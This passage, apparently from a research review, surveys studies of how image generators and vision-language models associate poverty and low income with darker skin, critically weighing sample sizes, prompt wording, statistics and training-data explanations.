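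The link between "poor" and dark skin seems to have been fairly specific to poverty, rather than part of a general tendency to give dark skin to anyone described unfavourably. Fraser and colleagues had expected darker skin for the whole set of adjectives about lacking power or status, such as "powerless", "passive" and "meek", but they found no significant difference in skin colour between that set and its opposites. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew lighter skin for adjectives suggesting an unfriendly or untrustworthy character, including "threatening".

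Twelve pictures is a very small sample. A generator that drew dark and light skin equally often would still produce nine or more dark-skinned people about 7 percent of the time. With 32 adjectives, one was also likely to stand out in each generator by chance. The best reason to take the result seriously is that the same adjective stood out in three generators, which would rarely happen by chance. Agreement between the labellers on skin colour was moderate (a kappa of 0.54 to 0.64), and Fraser and colleagues call their results preliminary.

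### From Africa to poverty

These prompts all specify that the person is poor. Bianchi and colleagues came close to testing for the reverse stereotype, that dark-skinned people are poor, by asking Stable Diffusion for images of men of different nationalities with their cars and houses. The American's car was new and shiny, while the Ethiopian's was in bad condition.

The researchers tried to override this too. The prompt "An African man and his fancy house" produced a simple hut or a broken structure, as did a request for his mansion. When they asked for "a wealthy African man and his house", the house stayed the same but the man wore a suit. The generator had apparently depicted his wealth through Western clothing. A Google image search for an African man and his mansion found a richly dressed man in front of an ornate house, so such pictures existed online.

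DALL-E 2's images of an African man and an American man standing next to a house differed in a similar way. When it was prompted for both men in one picture, the house was in good condition and looked American.

Bianchi and colleagues show only one or two pictures for each of these prompts, which is too few to estimate how often this happens. The prompts also name a place rather than a skin tone. Average incomes differ between Ethiopia and the United States, which could explain some of the difference in the cars, but hardly the failure to draw a mansion when asked for one. A cleaner test would keep the country the same, vary the person's skin tone, and compare the houses.

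### One generator family across three versions

Wilson and colleagues provided the first measurements of skin in images of people the prompt described as poor. They generated 50 front-facing photos of someone "working class or poor" with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, and another 50 of "a person" with no stigma mentioned.

| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | Version XL |
|---|---|---|---|
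| Average L*, "working class or poor" | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |
| Average L*, no stigma named | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Difference | 5.6 | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Variety of skin tone (ΔE), "working class or poor" | 8.6 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Variety of skin tone (ΔE), no stigma named | 8.0 | 8.4 | 4.8 |

Every version drew poor people with darker skin, but the difference was small in the first two. In version 1.5, their average skin still counted as light by the usual threshold of 60. In version XL, the gap grew from less than one step on the Monk scale to nearly three, if one step is about 7.4 points of L*, as Cook and colleagues found for real skin. The poor people in XL's images were only about 5 points lighter than the people it drew when the prompt specified a Black or African American person (32.7).

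In their table, Wilson and colleagues test whether each version differs from the one before it, but not whether the poor differ from people with no named stigma. The overall spread of skin tones allows a rough check of that. With 50 pictures per prompt, two averages would usually differ by chance by no more than about 4.3 points in the first two versions and 3.2 points in XL. The gaps in the first two versions are just outside that range, and a few of the 93 stigmatised identities in the study would be expected to differ that much by chance. The gap in XL is much too large to be due to chance.

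However, the result comes from a single prompt wording that combines poor and working-class people. A working-class electrician may not be poor. If "poor" alone makes the generator draw darker skin, adding "working class" could have weakened the effect, but one prompt isn't enough to tell. Lighting could also contribute to the gap, although the request for daylight and a neutral background should have limited that.

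Version XL's pictures also varied less. The standard deviation of L* across all the pictures fell from about 11 in the earlier versions to 8.2, 19 to 32 percent lower than in three collections of real faces. About two thirds of XL's pictures of people with stigmatised identities were within 5 ΔE of the average for their prompt, compared with less than a third in the earlier versions. Wilson and colleagues describe this as a flattening of stigmatised groups, whose members increasingly look alike.

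Poor people are an exception to that flattening. Their skin tone varied more in XL's images than that of people with no stigma named (6.6 against 4.8), whereas in version 2.1 it varied less. But their average in XL was still 20 points lower, so most of them must have been darker than its typical person.

### The very poor and the badly paid

The composite portraits by Ding and colleagues come from the same generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and help show which words in a prompt produce darker skin. For each of 40 prompts, the researchers generated a large batch of pictures, aligned the faces and took the median colour at every point. They then matched each portrait's skin to the closest step on the Monk scale.

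| Monk step | Some of the composite portraits |
|---|---|
| 5 | Doctor, pharmacist, software engineer, receptionist |
| 6 | Banker, business executive, trust-funder, janitor, construction worker, farmer |
| 7 | Member of an elite, philanthropist, astronaut, cab driver, welfare recipient |
| 8 | Homeless person, street vendor, immigrant, refugee, prisoner |
| 9 | Deportee, convict |

Ding and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups such as "white-collar", "marginalised" and "criminal", and found that the groups accounted for 59 percent of the variation in skin tone. This strong pattern isn't mainly about poverty. Half of the six marginalised identities concern migration, and the criminal identities had darker skin on average (8.2, compared with 7.8 for the marginalised ones). Only the homeless person and the welfare recipient are poor more or less by definition, and the welfare recipient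 was no darker than the member of an elite or the astronaut.

None of the 40 prompts was "a poor person" or "a person", so the composites don't show how far either of these two differs from the generator's default. A median also hides the spread in skin tone. A generator that drew half of its homeless people with very light skin and half with very dark skin could produce the same portrait as one that drew them all with medium skin.

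The portraits of the janitor and the construction worker matched the same skin-tone step as the banker's. Wilson and colleagues found a similar pattern for XL. People with less than a high school education had an average L* of 63.3, which is lighter than the average for people with no stigma named, and the group of identities covering manual and service work averaged 59.6. In this generator, low-status work and little schooling had almost no effect on skin tone, while "working class or poor" had a very large one.

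Other generators do seem to connect low-status jobs with darker skin. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes an analysis of 30 occupations in which more than two thirds of the doctors and chief executives had light skin and hardly any had dark skin. Janitors and construction workers had darker skin. The prompt "a smiling person" also produced mostly light-skinned people, so part of the difference between jobs may be that professionals resemble the generator's default.

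Bianchi and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's images of chefs and cooks. In the United States, chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks on average and have more prestige, but a larger share of cooks identify as white. Stable Diffusion reversed this, drawing most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Copying or exaggerating the real make-up of the two jobs would not produce that reversal, so Bianchi and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion tied whiteness to prestige.

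The evidence for the reversal is weaker because the researchers had no Latino category. They used CLIP to convert each generated face into a list of numbers, then classified the face as white, Black or Asian according to which group's average in a set of photographs was closest. American labour statistics record Latino ethnicity separately from race, so many of the "white" cooks in them are Latino. The generator could have drawn plausible Latino cooks whom the researchers then classified as Black or Asian.

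### The same job with a richer or poorer family

Comparing jobs can't isolate the effect of pay, because a shepherd and a data scientist also differ in where they probably live, how much sun they get and which countries' photographs show them. In the most informative study so far of the link between dark skin and poverty, Maurya and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the job the same and changing only a statement about income.

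The researchers chose 210 occupations from an international classification and replaced some titles with local ones, such as "boda boda driver" for a motorcycle taxi driver in East Africa. In the basic prompt, they asked for a hyperrealistic portrait of, for example, "an accountant from a high income family", facing the camera for a government identity card. A second version replaced "high" with "low". In a stricter version of each prompt, they also asked for no make-up, a neutral expression and a plain background.

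That made four prompts for each occupation. Three commercial generators each drew one picture per prompt, or 840 pictures per generator. The researchers report 2,515 usable portraits out of 2,520, but the 15 failures they list would leave 2,505. GPT-5 mini then rated each face's skin tone on the Monk scale, with the possible errors already described.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT-5 Image mini | Grok 2 Image |
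|---|---|---|---|
| Average Monk step, high income | 2.88 | 3.52 | 4.26 |
| Average Monk step, low income | 4.42 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Variance, high income | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.17 |
| Variance, low income | 1.26 | 0.89 | 1.43 |
| Cohen's *d* | −1.57 | −1.82 | −0.70 |
| Light skin (steps 1–5), high income | 100.0% | 97.9% | 91.4% |
| Light skin (steps 1–5), low income | 83.7% | 59.7% | 65.0% |

Every generator drew darker people when the family had a low income. The effect sizes follow from the averages and variances. For Gemini:

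d = (2.88 − 4.42) / √[(0.67 + 1.26) / 2] = −1.54 / 0.98 = −1.57

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1.57 means that when one high-income and one low-income portrait are picked at random, the low-income person will have darker skin about 87 percent of the time. The figure would be about 90 percent for GPT-5 Image mini and 69 percent for Grok 2, compared with 50 percent if income made no difference. Resampling the pictures gave ranges for *d* well away from zero for all three generators, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

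Across the three generators, most people from low-income families were still shown with light skin (69.4 percent, compared with 96.4 percent of people from high-income families). A user who asked for a single worker from a low-income family would therefore probably see a light-skinned one. The share of dark-skinned people was more than eight times as high in the low-income group, at 30.6 percent, but the ratio is that large because the share in the high-income group was only 3.6 percent.

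This looks much milder than the faces that Bianchi and colleagues saw in 2022, when even poor people whom the prompt called white mostly had dark skin. The milder wording of the new prompt could explain the difference. "A poor person" describes someone only by their poverty, while "an accountant from a low income family" also has a profession and an identity card. Finding out whether the generators have improved would require running the old prompt on the new ones.

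The shares of light skin also give a misleading comparison of how strongly the generators link dark skin to poverty. Gemini's share fell by 16 percentage points between high and low incomes, while Grok's fell by 26. But Gemini's average skin tone moved almost twice as far as Grok's, by 1.54 steps compared with 0.79, mostly within the tones counted as light. GPT-5 Image mini has the largest difference on all of these measures, though its average moved only slightly further than Gemini's.

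The stricter prompts narrowed the gap slightly, from 1.65 to 1.43 steps for Gemini, from 1.69 to 1.52 for GPT-5 Image mini and from 0.95 to 0.64 for Grok 2. The uncertainty range for each reduction includes zero, so the extra instructions may not have helped. Most of the gap in skin tone remained even with a plain background and a bare face, which makes scenery or make-up less likely to be the main cause. The generators could still vary the clothes and the light on the face.

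Each job appears equally often in both income groups, so differences between jobs can't explain the result. The researchers note that they pooled the pictures instead of comparing the two versions of each job. This hardly affects the size of the gap, because in a balanced design the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the averages. A paired analysis might have given a more precise estimate of the gap, and it would have shown whether the gap appears in most jobs or comes from a minority of them.

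The prompts describe the income of the person's family, and a lawyer from a low-income family may earn a great deal. The experiment therefore shows that the generators associate a poorer background with darker skin, but it doesn't show whether "a badly paid lawyer" would have the same effect. The word "family" may also matter, since it could lead a generator to depict a particular ethnic origin. All the prompts were in English. Maurya and colleagues expect that Hindi prompts, for example, might bring in caste, which overlaps with income but is distinct from it.

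### Whether poverty darkens or wealth lightens

Every prompt in the experiment mentioned income. The gap could therefore arise because "low income" makes a generator draw people with darker skin, because "high income" makes it draw people with lighter skin, or both. Linking wealth with light skin is a different stereotype from linking poverty with dark skin.

In Balestri's test of neutral prompts, which covered the same Gemini model, pictures of "a person" averaged 5.14 on the Monk scale, darker than both of Gemini's averages in the income experiment. This suggests that mentioning a high income lightened the skin a great deal. For OpenAI's models, by contrast, the difference may have come entirely from "low income", because GPT Image 1.5 averaged 3.52 for "a person", exactly the average for high-income people from GPT-5 Image mini.

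Neither comparison is reliable, because Balestri measured pixels while Maurya and colleagues used a model's ratings, and the two methods could easily differ by a step or more. Balestri's prompts also named no job and didn't ask for an identity photograph, and the two studies used different OpenAI generators. Maurya and colleagues could have settled the matter by requesting each occupation again without mentioning income, which would have taken 1,260 extra pictures for the basic and strict prompts together.

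Gemini drew about 420 people from high-income families, and none had skin darker than step 5. The occupations included rickshaw drivers and boda boda drivers, whom a generator would normally place in South Asia or East Africa. Even without a neutral prompt to show Gemini's default, this result is erasure as well as stereotyping, because dark-skinned people from well-off families were missing from the output.

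### Which jobs came out darkest

Maurya and colleagues also ranked the 210 occupations by skin tone, combining the high- and low-income versions. The ten lightest averaged 3.36 and included pharmacists, business analysts and data scientists. The ten darkest averaged 5.25 and included rickshaw drivers, herdsmen and shepherds. The researchers call this 1.89-step difference systematic colorism.

Much of that difference could be due to chance. Each occupation's average is based on only 12 pictures, four from each generator, and the most extreme averages in a long list tend to be the ones that chance has shifted most. Judging by the spread of scores in the study, the ten lightest and ten darkest of 210 such averages would differ by about 1.2 steps even if occupation had no effect.

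The kinds of job at each end of the skin-tone range are better evidence than the size of the gap, because chance would not put the professionals at one end and the herders at the other. But all three generators drew "plumber junior" with some of the lightest skin, which doesn't fit a simple division between professional and manual work. Several of the jobs drawn with the darkest skin are also specific to poorer countries. A generator that draws an auto rickshaw driver with brown skin may be responding to the word "rickshaw", since most auto rickshaw drivers live in South Asia and other parts of the global South.

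Grok 2 had the largest difference in skin tone between jobs drawn with lighter and darker skin, and the smallest between high and low family incomes. GPT-5 Image mini had the reverse. This might mean that the generators learned separate associations for kinds of work and family background. But the study is too small to rank the generators by job, because each generator's average for a job comes from only four pictures, and Grok's skin tones varied the most, which would widen its extremes by chance.

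### Generators where the link seems weak

Some tests have found little or no connection between pay and appearance. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) compares how Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, draw people in low- and high-income jobs. Stable Diffusion drew a larger share of Latinos in the low-income jobs (32 percent) than in the high-income ones. Flux-1 drew mostly white people in both, so it showed little racial difference between the two groups.

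Flux-1 would pass an audit that looked only for a link between race and pay, but it is still unfair to the people it left out. The absence of a link here may also be weak evidence of how the generator would depict people with darker skin if a prompt did produce them.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (November 2026) covers three more generators: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell, another model from Black Forest Labs. Its prompts name 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, with 100 pictures for each. Among the workers in Flux Schnell's pictures whom software classified as Black, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between skin lightness and the median American earnings in their jobs.

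This is a direct test for colorism within a racial group, and it deserves weight because null results often go unnoticed. Two features of the test could hide a real effect. First, the lighter faces in badly paid jobs were notably in jobs that people associate with women, such as nail technician and nursing assistant. If the generator draws women with lighter skin than men, that would offset any tendency to give badly paid workers darker skin. Second, the software classifies race partly by skin tone. If Flux Schnell drew some well-paid workers with much lighter skin, the software might have labelled them something other than Black, which would have removed them from the comparison.

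Imagen 4 Fast would be hard to test in this way. Only 172 of its roughly 15,000 pictures showed someone the software classified as Black, and only 40 had an L* below 40, whereas the average L* for poor people drawn by Stable Diffusion XL was below 40.

None of these prompts describes anyone as poor, so the audit doesn't contradict the results for "poor" in older generators. Maurya and colleagues' experiment has the most recent results for prompts that mention a low income, but Google, OpenAI and xAI have since released newer models. Repeating the experiment with those models would be straightforward because the researchers published their prompts, code and pictures. Adding "a poor person", "a white poor person" and a version with no mention of income would make the results comparable with every earlier study.

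## Whether models judge darker-skinned people in photographs to be poorer

Researchers can also run the test in the opposite direction by showing a vision-language model a photograph and asking how much the person in it earns. If the model gives lower figures for dark-skinned people, it could disadvantage them in tasks such as screening job applicants.

Ordinary photographs are a weak test of this because they differ in more than the people's faces. For *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 pictures from Google Images and had models describe them. "Laptop" and "desk" appeared unusually often in descriptions of Asian people, probably because the photographs contained laptops and desks. Models also respond to signs of wealth in a setting. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024) reports that a family's income strongly predicted whether CLIP matched its photographs with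 positive or negative words.

One solution is to match the photographs. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) paired each picture of a darker-skinned person with the most similar picture of a lighter-skinned person and compared the captions. The counterfactual method offers tighter control. Researchers edit a single photograph to change only the face's apparent race, so clothes and setting can't explain a difference in the model's answers.

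### One photograph with ten faces

Haodong Chen and colleagues used this method in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: chief executive, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. They then used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photograph, 480 pictures in all, in which the person appeared to be a white, Black, Asian, Latino or Middle Eastern man or woman.

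The editing worked fairly well. Pixels inside the face changed about six times as much as those outside it, and GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9 percent of the sampled versions. But about 12 percent of the versions had a different facial expression from most others made from the same photograph.

The edits changed skin tone and facial features together, so the results concern apparent race and can't isolate the effect of skin tone. Thong and colleagues changed skin colour alone and found that software tended to classify people with lighter skin as more feminine, but they did not test judgements of income.

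Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and DeepSeek-VL2. DeepSeek-VL2 often gave the same answer whatever the picture, so the main findings come from the other four.

In the first task, a model chose the likely higher earner from two versions of the same photograph. The ten versions of each photograph make 45 pairs, or 2,160 across the 48 photographs. The model saw each pair twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers kept the result only if it chose the same version both times. They repeated the task for education.

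The models usually judged white men to be richer than the people they were compared with, and they judged Black women to be poorer in nearly every comparison with many of the other groups. White faces also tended to be judged richer and Black faces poorer when men and women were analyzed separately. For pairings of groups, such as Black women and white men, the table gives the average share of comparisons won by the group more often judged richer. This share would be 50 percent for a model with no preference. The table also gives the share of pairings in which one group was judged richer more than 90 percent of the time.

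| Model | Income: winner's average share | Income: pairings over 90% | Education: winner's average share | Education: pairings over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 79% | 92% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% | 89% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89% | 63% | 68% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 59% | 75% | 16% |

These figures combine race with gender, and all four models tended to choose men as the higher earners. But gender can't explain all of the results. Gemini had about 36 lopsided pairings on income, and only 25 of the 45 pairings compared a man with a woman, so at least ten of the lopsided ones must have compared two people of the same gender but different apparent race.

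### Guessing a salary and setting one

In the second task, the model was given one picture and chose the person's salary from six brackets, ranging from under $20,000 to over $100,000. The models assigned lower salaries to most non-white groups than to white people. The gap was larger for GPT-5 and Llama than for Gemini and Qwen. The racial pattern was less consistent for education.

When the researchers repeated the salary question with some randomness in the answers, they measured a race gap of −0.13 (uncertainty range −0.20 to −0.06). By their definition, that would mean salaries about 13 percent below those guessed for white people. They give one overall figure rather than one for each model or racial group. The single-picture results also depend more on the choice of photographs. In four of the eight combinations of model and question that Chen and colleagues checked, the average race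 effect could plausibly have been zero.

In the third task, the model played a hiring manager who saw an occupation, a short biography and a portrait, then recommended a salary. The researchers paired every portrait with 50 biographies for its occupation, making 24,000 cases. Changing only the face changed the recommended salary, and some models recommended much lower salaries for chief executives who weren't white than for white ones. Across all occupations, though, the race effect was statistically significant only for Llama. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for GPT-5 (p = 0.055) and was far from significant for Gemini (p = 0.47).

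A weak overall result can hide effects in particular jobs. Gemini's recommendations differed significantly by race for cooks, nurses and teachers, but not for chief executives, doctors or lawyers. If a model favours one group in some jobs and disfavours it in others, the differences partly cancel out in the overall result.

### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

The wording of the first task limits what its results can show. The model was prompted to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. Many Americans do associate Black people with poverty, so a model that chose the white face may have been predicting public opinion correctly.

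A model can report a stereotype that other people believe without applying it, that is, without the stereotype changing the model's own estimates or decisions. A model used to study prejudice needs to be able to report stereotypes, but an employer screening applicants would want one that doesn't apply them.

Chen and colleagues tested other wordings only for the relationship between the two pictures. They described the pair as one person in two versions, as two different people edited from one photograph, or as two different people. In this test, which was based on four photographs, at most 2.7 percent of the choices changed. All three wordings kept the request to estimate society's judgement, so the test can't show whether a model is applying the stereotype itself or only reporting it as society's view.

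The other two tasks asked directly. One asked "What is this person's annual salary?", and the other requested a hiring recommendation. The racial pattern persisted in the salary guesses, which is evidence that at least some models not only encode the association but also apply it. The pattern was weaker and less consistent in the hiring task. The change of wording may partly explain this, but so may the biographies, which gave the models information besides a face. To separate the two effects, researchers could show models the same pairs twice, asking once who earns more and once whom most people would expect to earn more.

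Asking a model directly doesn't always reveal its stereotypes. *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) cites psychological research showing that people who consciously reject stereotypes can still have implicit biases. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) makes a similar distinction for language models, measuring the stereotypes they express about African Americans separately from those that appear when they process African American English with no mention of race.

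### Earlier tests with parallel pictures

Before the face-only study, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) introduced PAIRS, a set of generated pictures, in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*. They used Midjourney to draw a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in almost identical scenes. Twenty of the scenes showed everyday activities, such as cooking or riding a bus, that give little indication of a person's status.

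The researchers asked four early open models five questions about each picture, including whether the person was wealthy or poor and whether they lived in the inner city or the suburbs. A high-status answer scored 1, a low-status answer −1 and a refusal 0. White people had higher average scores with three models, and the difference was statistically significant for two. Three models also labeled white people wealthy more often, and all four were more likely to place them in the suburbs.

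These results are mixed, and the models are now several generations old. The stories the models wrote are more interesting because they help show whether a model applies a stereotype, rather than only having learned it. When Fraser and Kiritchenko asked for text about a runner, LLaVA wrote that a Black man grew up in a "low-income neighborhood" and that a white woman had successful parents and went to a top private school. The prompt didn't ask about money or what Americans think. The two runners also differ in gender, and the contrast between two stories could be chance, but in general the text about Black people referred more often to low incomes and overcoming hardship.

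### What CLIP associates with Black faces

Researchers can measure how closely CLIP matches a face with a phrase about status. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 374 words with photographs from FairFace, a collection of more than 108,000 faces balanced by race and gender. For each word, they calculated an effect size comparing one group's faces with all the others.

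In OpenCLIP, the words most strongly associated with Black faces were "welfare-dependent" in the behaviour category and "underprivileged" in the health category. Both scored 0.2, a small effect, while "ghetto" scored 0.42. OpenAI's original CLIP associated "rich" with East Asian people. A version adjusted to reduce gender bias associated "rich" more strongly with white people than the original did.

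Hamidieh and colleagues argue that any association must come from the model because each picture contains only a face, but pictures of faces also differ in expression and lighting. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) varied race, gender, age, smiling, lighting and pose separately across 18,000 synthetic faces. Smiling affected CLIP's associations more than age did, and lighting about as much as age did.

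The measure of "agency" covers socio-economic success. Of the six combinations of race and gender, CLIP matched frowning Black women least closely with words for positive agency. They did not stand out in the same way for negative agency, so CLIP did not necessarily associate them with failure. The differences between groups were clear in the synthetic faces but blurred in FairFace and another set of ordinary photographs, so using uncontrolled pictures can hide a bias as well as create the appearance of one.

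### Refusals and forced choices

A model that refuses to guess someone's income from their face may be giving the best answer. *CSR-Bench* (2026) takes this view and tests whether models recognise that appearance alone gives no factual basis for a social judgement. But refusals make bias harder to measure, because researchers treat them in different ways.

Suppose we ask a model which person is richer in 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one Black and one white face. It refuses to choose in 60 pairs and picks the white person in 36 of the other 40.

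| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Measured preference for the white face |
|---|---|
| Discard them | 36 / 40 = 90% |
| Count each as half a choice for either face | (36 + 30) / 100 = 66% |
| Force the model to choose | Anything from 36% to 96% |

Chen and colleagues discarded refusals. Huang and colleagues classified them as unbiased, which is equivalent to scoring them as zero, as in PAIRS. Three of the models Huang and colleagues tested refused the multiple-choice questions about income and education, but a model can refuse those questions and still apply the stereotype in a story or a hiring recommendation.

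Refusals probably don't explain the income result in the face-only study. Chen and colleagues discarded 13 percent of those comparisons, some because the model gave a different answer when the order changed. If that rate applied evenly to Gemini and each discarded comparison counted as a tie, the average winner's share would fall only from 93 to about 88 percent.

Forcing a choice can also make a slight preference look extreme. If a model assigns a 51 percent probability to one of two faces and always gives the likelier answer, it will choose that face every time. That could be why the paired comparisons were so one-sided while the salary guesses differed more modestly. Some tests of written stereotypes avoid the problem by including "unknown" among the answers, including a benchmark that *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses.

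Other tests of vision-language models do not let the models refuse to answer. In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) restricted three open models to the listed answers and found that the models rated darker-skinned people lower in status. This is one of the few results about skin tone itself, but an image generator drew the portraits from separate prompts and may have given darker-skinned people poorer clothes, which could have lowered their ratings.

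In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) edited one feature at a time in 500 generated faces and asked six open models to make 25 forced-choice judgements. The choice between "wealthy" and "poor" was among the most sensitive to appearance, and clothing changed the answers more than any other edited feature. Averaged across all 25 judgements, ethnicity had about half as much influence as age or body type, but it could matter more for judgements of wealth.

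### Why the two directions can differ

Google's Gemini models link dark skin with poverty both when generating images and when judging faces. The image generator gave darker skin to people from low-income families, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked white faces over Black ones as the higher earners. Neither result implies the other, because the share of poor people who have dark skin can differ from the share of dark-skinned people who are poor.

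The two tasks can also use different parts of a model. Several image generators process prompts with CLIP's text encoder, while many vision-language models process pictures with its image encoder. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) found that the two encoders have different biases. Typical ones include racial bias in the text encoder and a link between gender and careers in the image encoder.

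Huang and colleagues devised a task in which they gave models partly completed personal information forms and recorded how each entry changed the others. With this task, researchers could enter a person's race and see which income a model fills in, then enter an income and see which race the same model fills in.

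## Where the association arises and what has been tried against it

The link between poverty and dark skin could come from the captioned photographs used to train a generator, the encoder that processes the prompt, the settings used to generate the image, or software that rewrites the prompt beforehand. Developers and researchers have tried remedies at most of these stages. Much of the evidence concerns gender or nationality, so applying it to poverty requires some inference.

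### The poor people in the training pictures

Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from LAION, a family of public datasets. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in one of these datasets. The software labeled about 28 percent as white, roughly four times the share it labeled as Black, the next largest group. It could not assign a race to more than half of the people.

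The researchers also had a vision-language model describe each person, then looked for topics that came up unusually often with each group. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

PMI(group, topic) = log [ P(group, topic) / (P(group) × P(topic)) ]

A score above zero means the group and the topic appear together more often than they would if they were unrelated. "Poverty/hunger" was among the topics most strongly linked to Black women. Those most strongly linked to white women included pregnancy, flowers and surfing.

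This is fairly direct evidence that the association exists in the training pictures, but a model wrote the descriptions, and its stereotypes may have influenced which people it described as poor or hungry. A high score also doesn't mean that most of the poor people in the dataset are Black. Suppose the dataset has four white people for every Black person, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to appear in a picture about poverty. Black people would then be 20 percent of the two groups overall and 43 percent of their poor, which is still less than half. A generator that copied those proportions would draw darker people for "poor" than for "person", but it would not give nearly every poor person dark skin.

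Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether skews in the data carry over to models. For each of more than 2,000 words, they measured how often pictures captioned with the word showed women, and compared this with how strongly CLIP and Stable Diffusion linked the word to women. The data predicted between 60 and 70 percent of the variation in the models' gender bias. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures paired the words with people who weren't white. Other researchers can request the labels and could use them to count the people of each apparent race in pictures captioned "poor".

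### What people leave out of captions

An image generator learns what "poor" looks like mainly from pictures whose captions use that word or a similar one. Few people would caption a snapshot of a neighbour "poor man". The word is probably more common in captions for charity appeals and news photographs, so the poor people a generator learns from may differ from poor people in photographs generally.

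Captions also mention race selectively. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* examines COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. The captions mentioned race for 0.54 percent of the people who appeared Black and 0.03 percent of those who appeared white. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports the same pattern in Dutch and German, with a few exceptions.

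Training on such captions gives a generator few examples of "white" describing a person. The word may therefore have had too little influence to counteract "poor" when Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person" and got mostly dark-skinned people.

*Who Defines Fairness?* offers a similar explanation for the failure of EntiGen, a remedy that adds demographic variations to the prompt. The target was equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, but EntiGen gave dark skin to 78 percent of people in high-status jobs and 93 percent of those in low-status jobs. Asking for dark skin had a strong effect, while asking for light skin did little. Captioning habits are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because ITI-GEN, a remedy that learns from reference photographs instead of relying on existing words for skin tone, also produced too many dark-skinned people.

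### How dialect changes skin tone

A prompt can affect the skin tone of the people in an image without mentioning race, poverty or any social group. Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues (2024) tested this with African American English in *DrawL*. They took prompts that a company's employees had typed while testing an image generator and edited them into 607 prompts about people, written in mainstream American English. The lead author, who speaks both dialects, then rewrote each one using a grammatical construction common in African American English. Each prompt had versions about a man, a woman and "a person", making 1,821 pairs in total.

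Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew four pictures for each prompt, and software rated the skin on the Monk scale. The researchers measured the association between dialect and skin tone with Cramér's V. For two dialects, it is:

V = √(χ² / n)

Here χ² measures how far the counts at each skin tone differ from those expected if dialect made no difference, and *n* is the number of people rated. V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Across all the constructions, V was 0.27, with darker skin for African American English, but results varied greatly between constructions.

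| Construction | Example | V | Change in skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Finna" for "about to" | "A person who finna break a house of legos" | 0.73 | Darker |
| "Done" for a completed action | "A person that done climbed into the hollow of a tree" | 0.44 | Darker |
| "Be" for a habit | "A person who be camping in the winter" | 0.41 | Darker |
| No "is" | "A person with a pig who real cute" | 0.25 | Darker |
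| "Ain't" | "Something ain't quite right with them" | 0.20 | Lighter |
| Two modal verbs | "A person that should ought to slow down while driving" | 0.14 | Lighter |

Williams and colleagues point out that "ain't" and double modals are also common in the Ozarks and the American Southeast, where most people are white. This fits the idea that the generator learned which people tend to appear with each way of writing, although the researchers proposed that explanation after seeing the results.

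The smaller values of V may be due to chance, because V is rarely exactly zero even when dialect has no effect. If the constructions had equal numbers of prompts, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.07 for each (√(9/1,600), since the scale has ten steps). The effect of "finna" is far too large to be chance, but the effect of double modals may not be.

This shows that a few grammatical words can change skin tone in generated images, but not that the word "poor" works in the same way. If people use "broke", "destitute" and "low-income" in captions for different groups, those words could also produce different faces.

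Williams and colleagues argue that the dialect effect is not simply harmful. The generator may only be reflecting how people caption their own photographs, and some users might like to see people who resemble them. But they also object that such a generator behaves as if nobody needs to see a Black doctor unless a Black person asks for one. Someone who imitates the dialect to mock its speakers would also get images of dark-skinned people. The objection is strongest for generators that draw hardly any dark-skinned people by default, because users would see dark-skinned people mainly when prompts are written in the dialect.

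### Whether models exaggerate their data

If a generator draws poor people with darker skin than the training pictures do, it has amplified the association. Measuring amplification requires choosing which training pictures to compare with the output, and the choice can change the answer. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, demonstrated this for gender in 62 occupations, using the formula:

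amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Among training pictures whose captions mentioned an engineer, 25 percent showed women, compared with 10 percent of the pictures of engineers that Stable Diffusion generated. The training share was 25 percentage points from an even split and the generated share was 40 points from it, so the model amplified the imbalance by 15 points.

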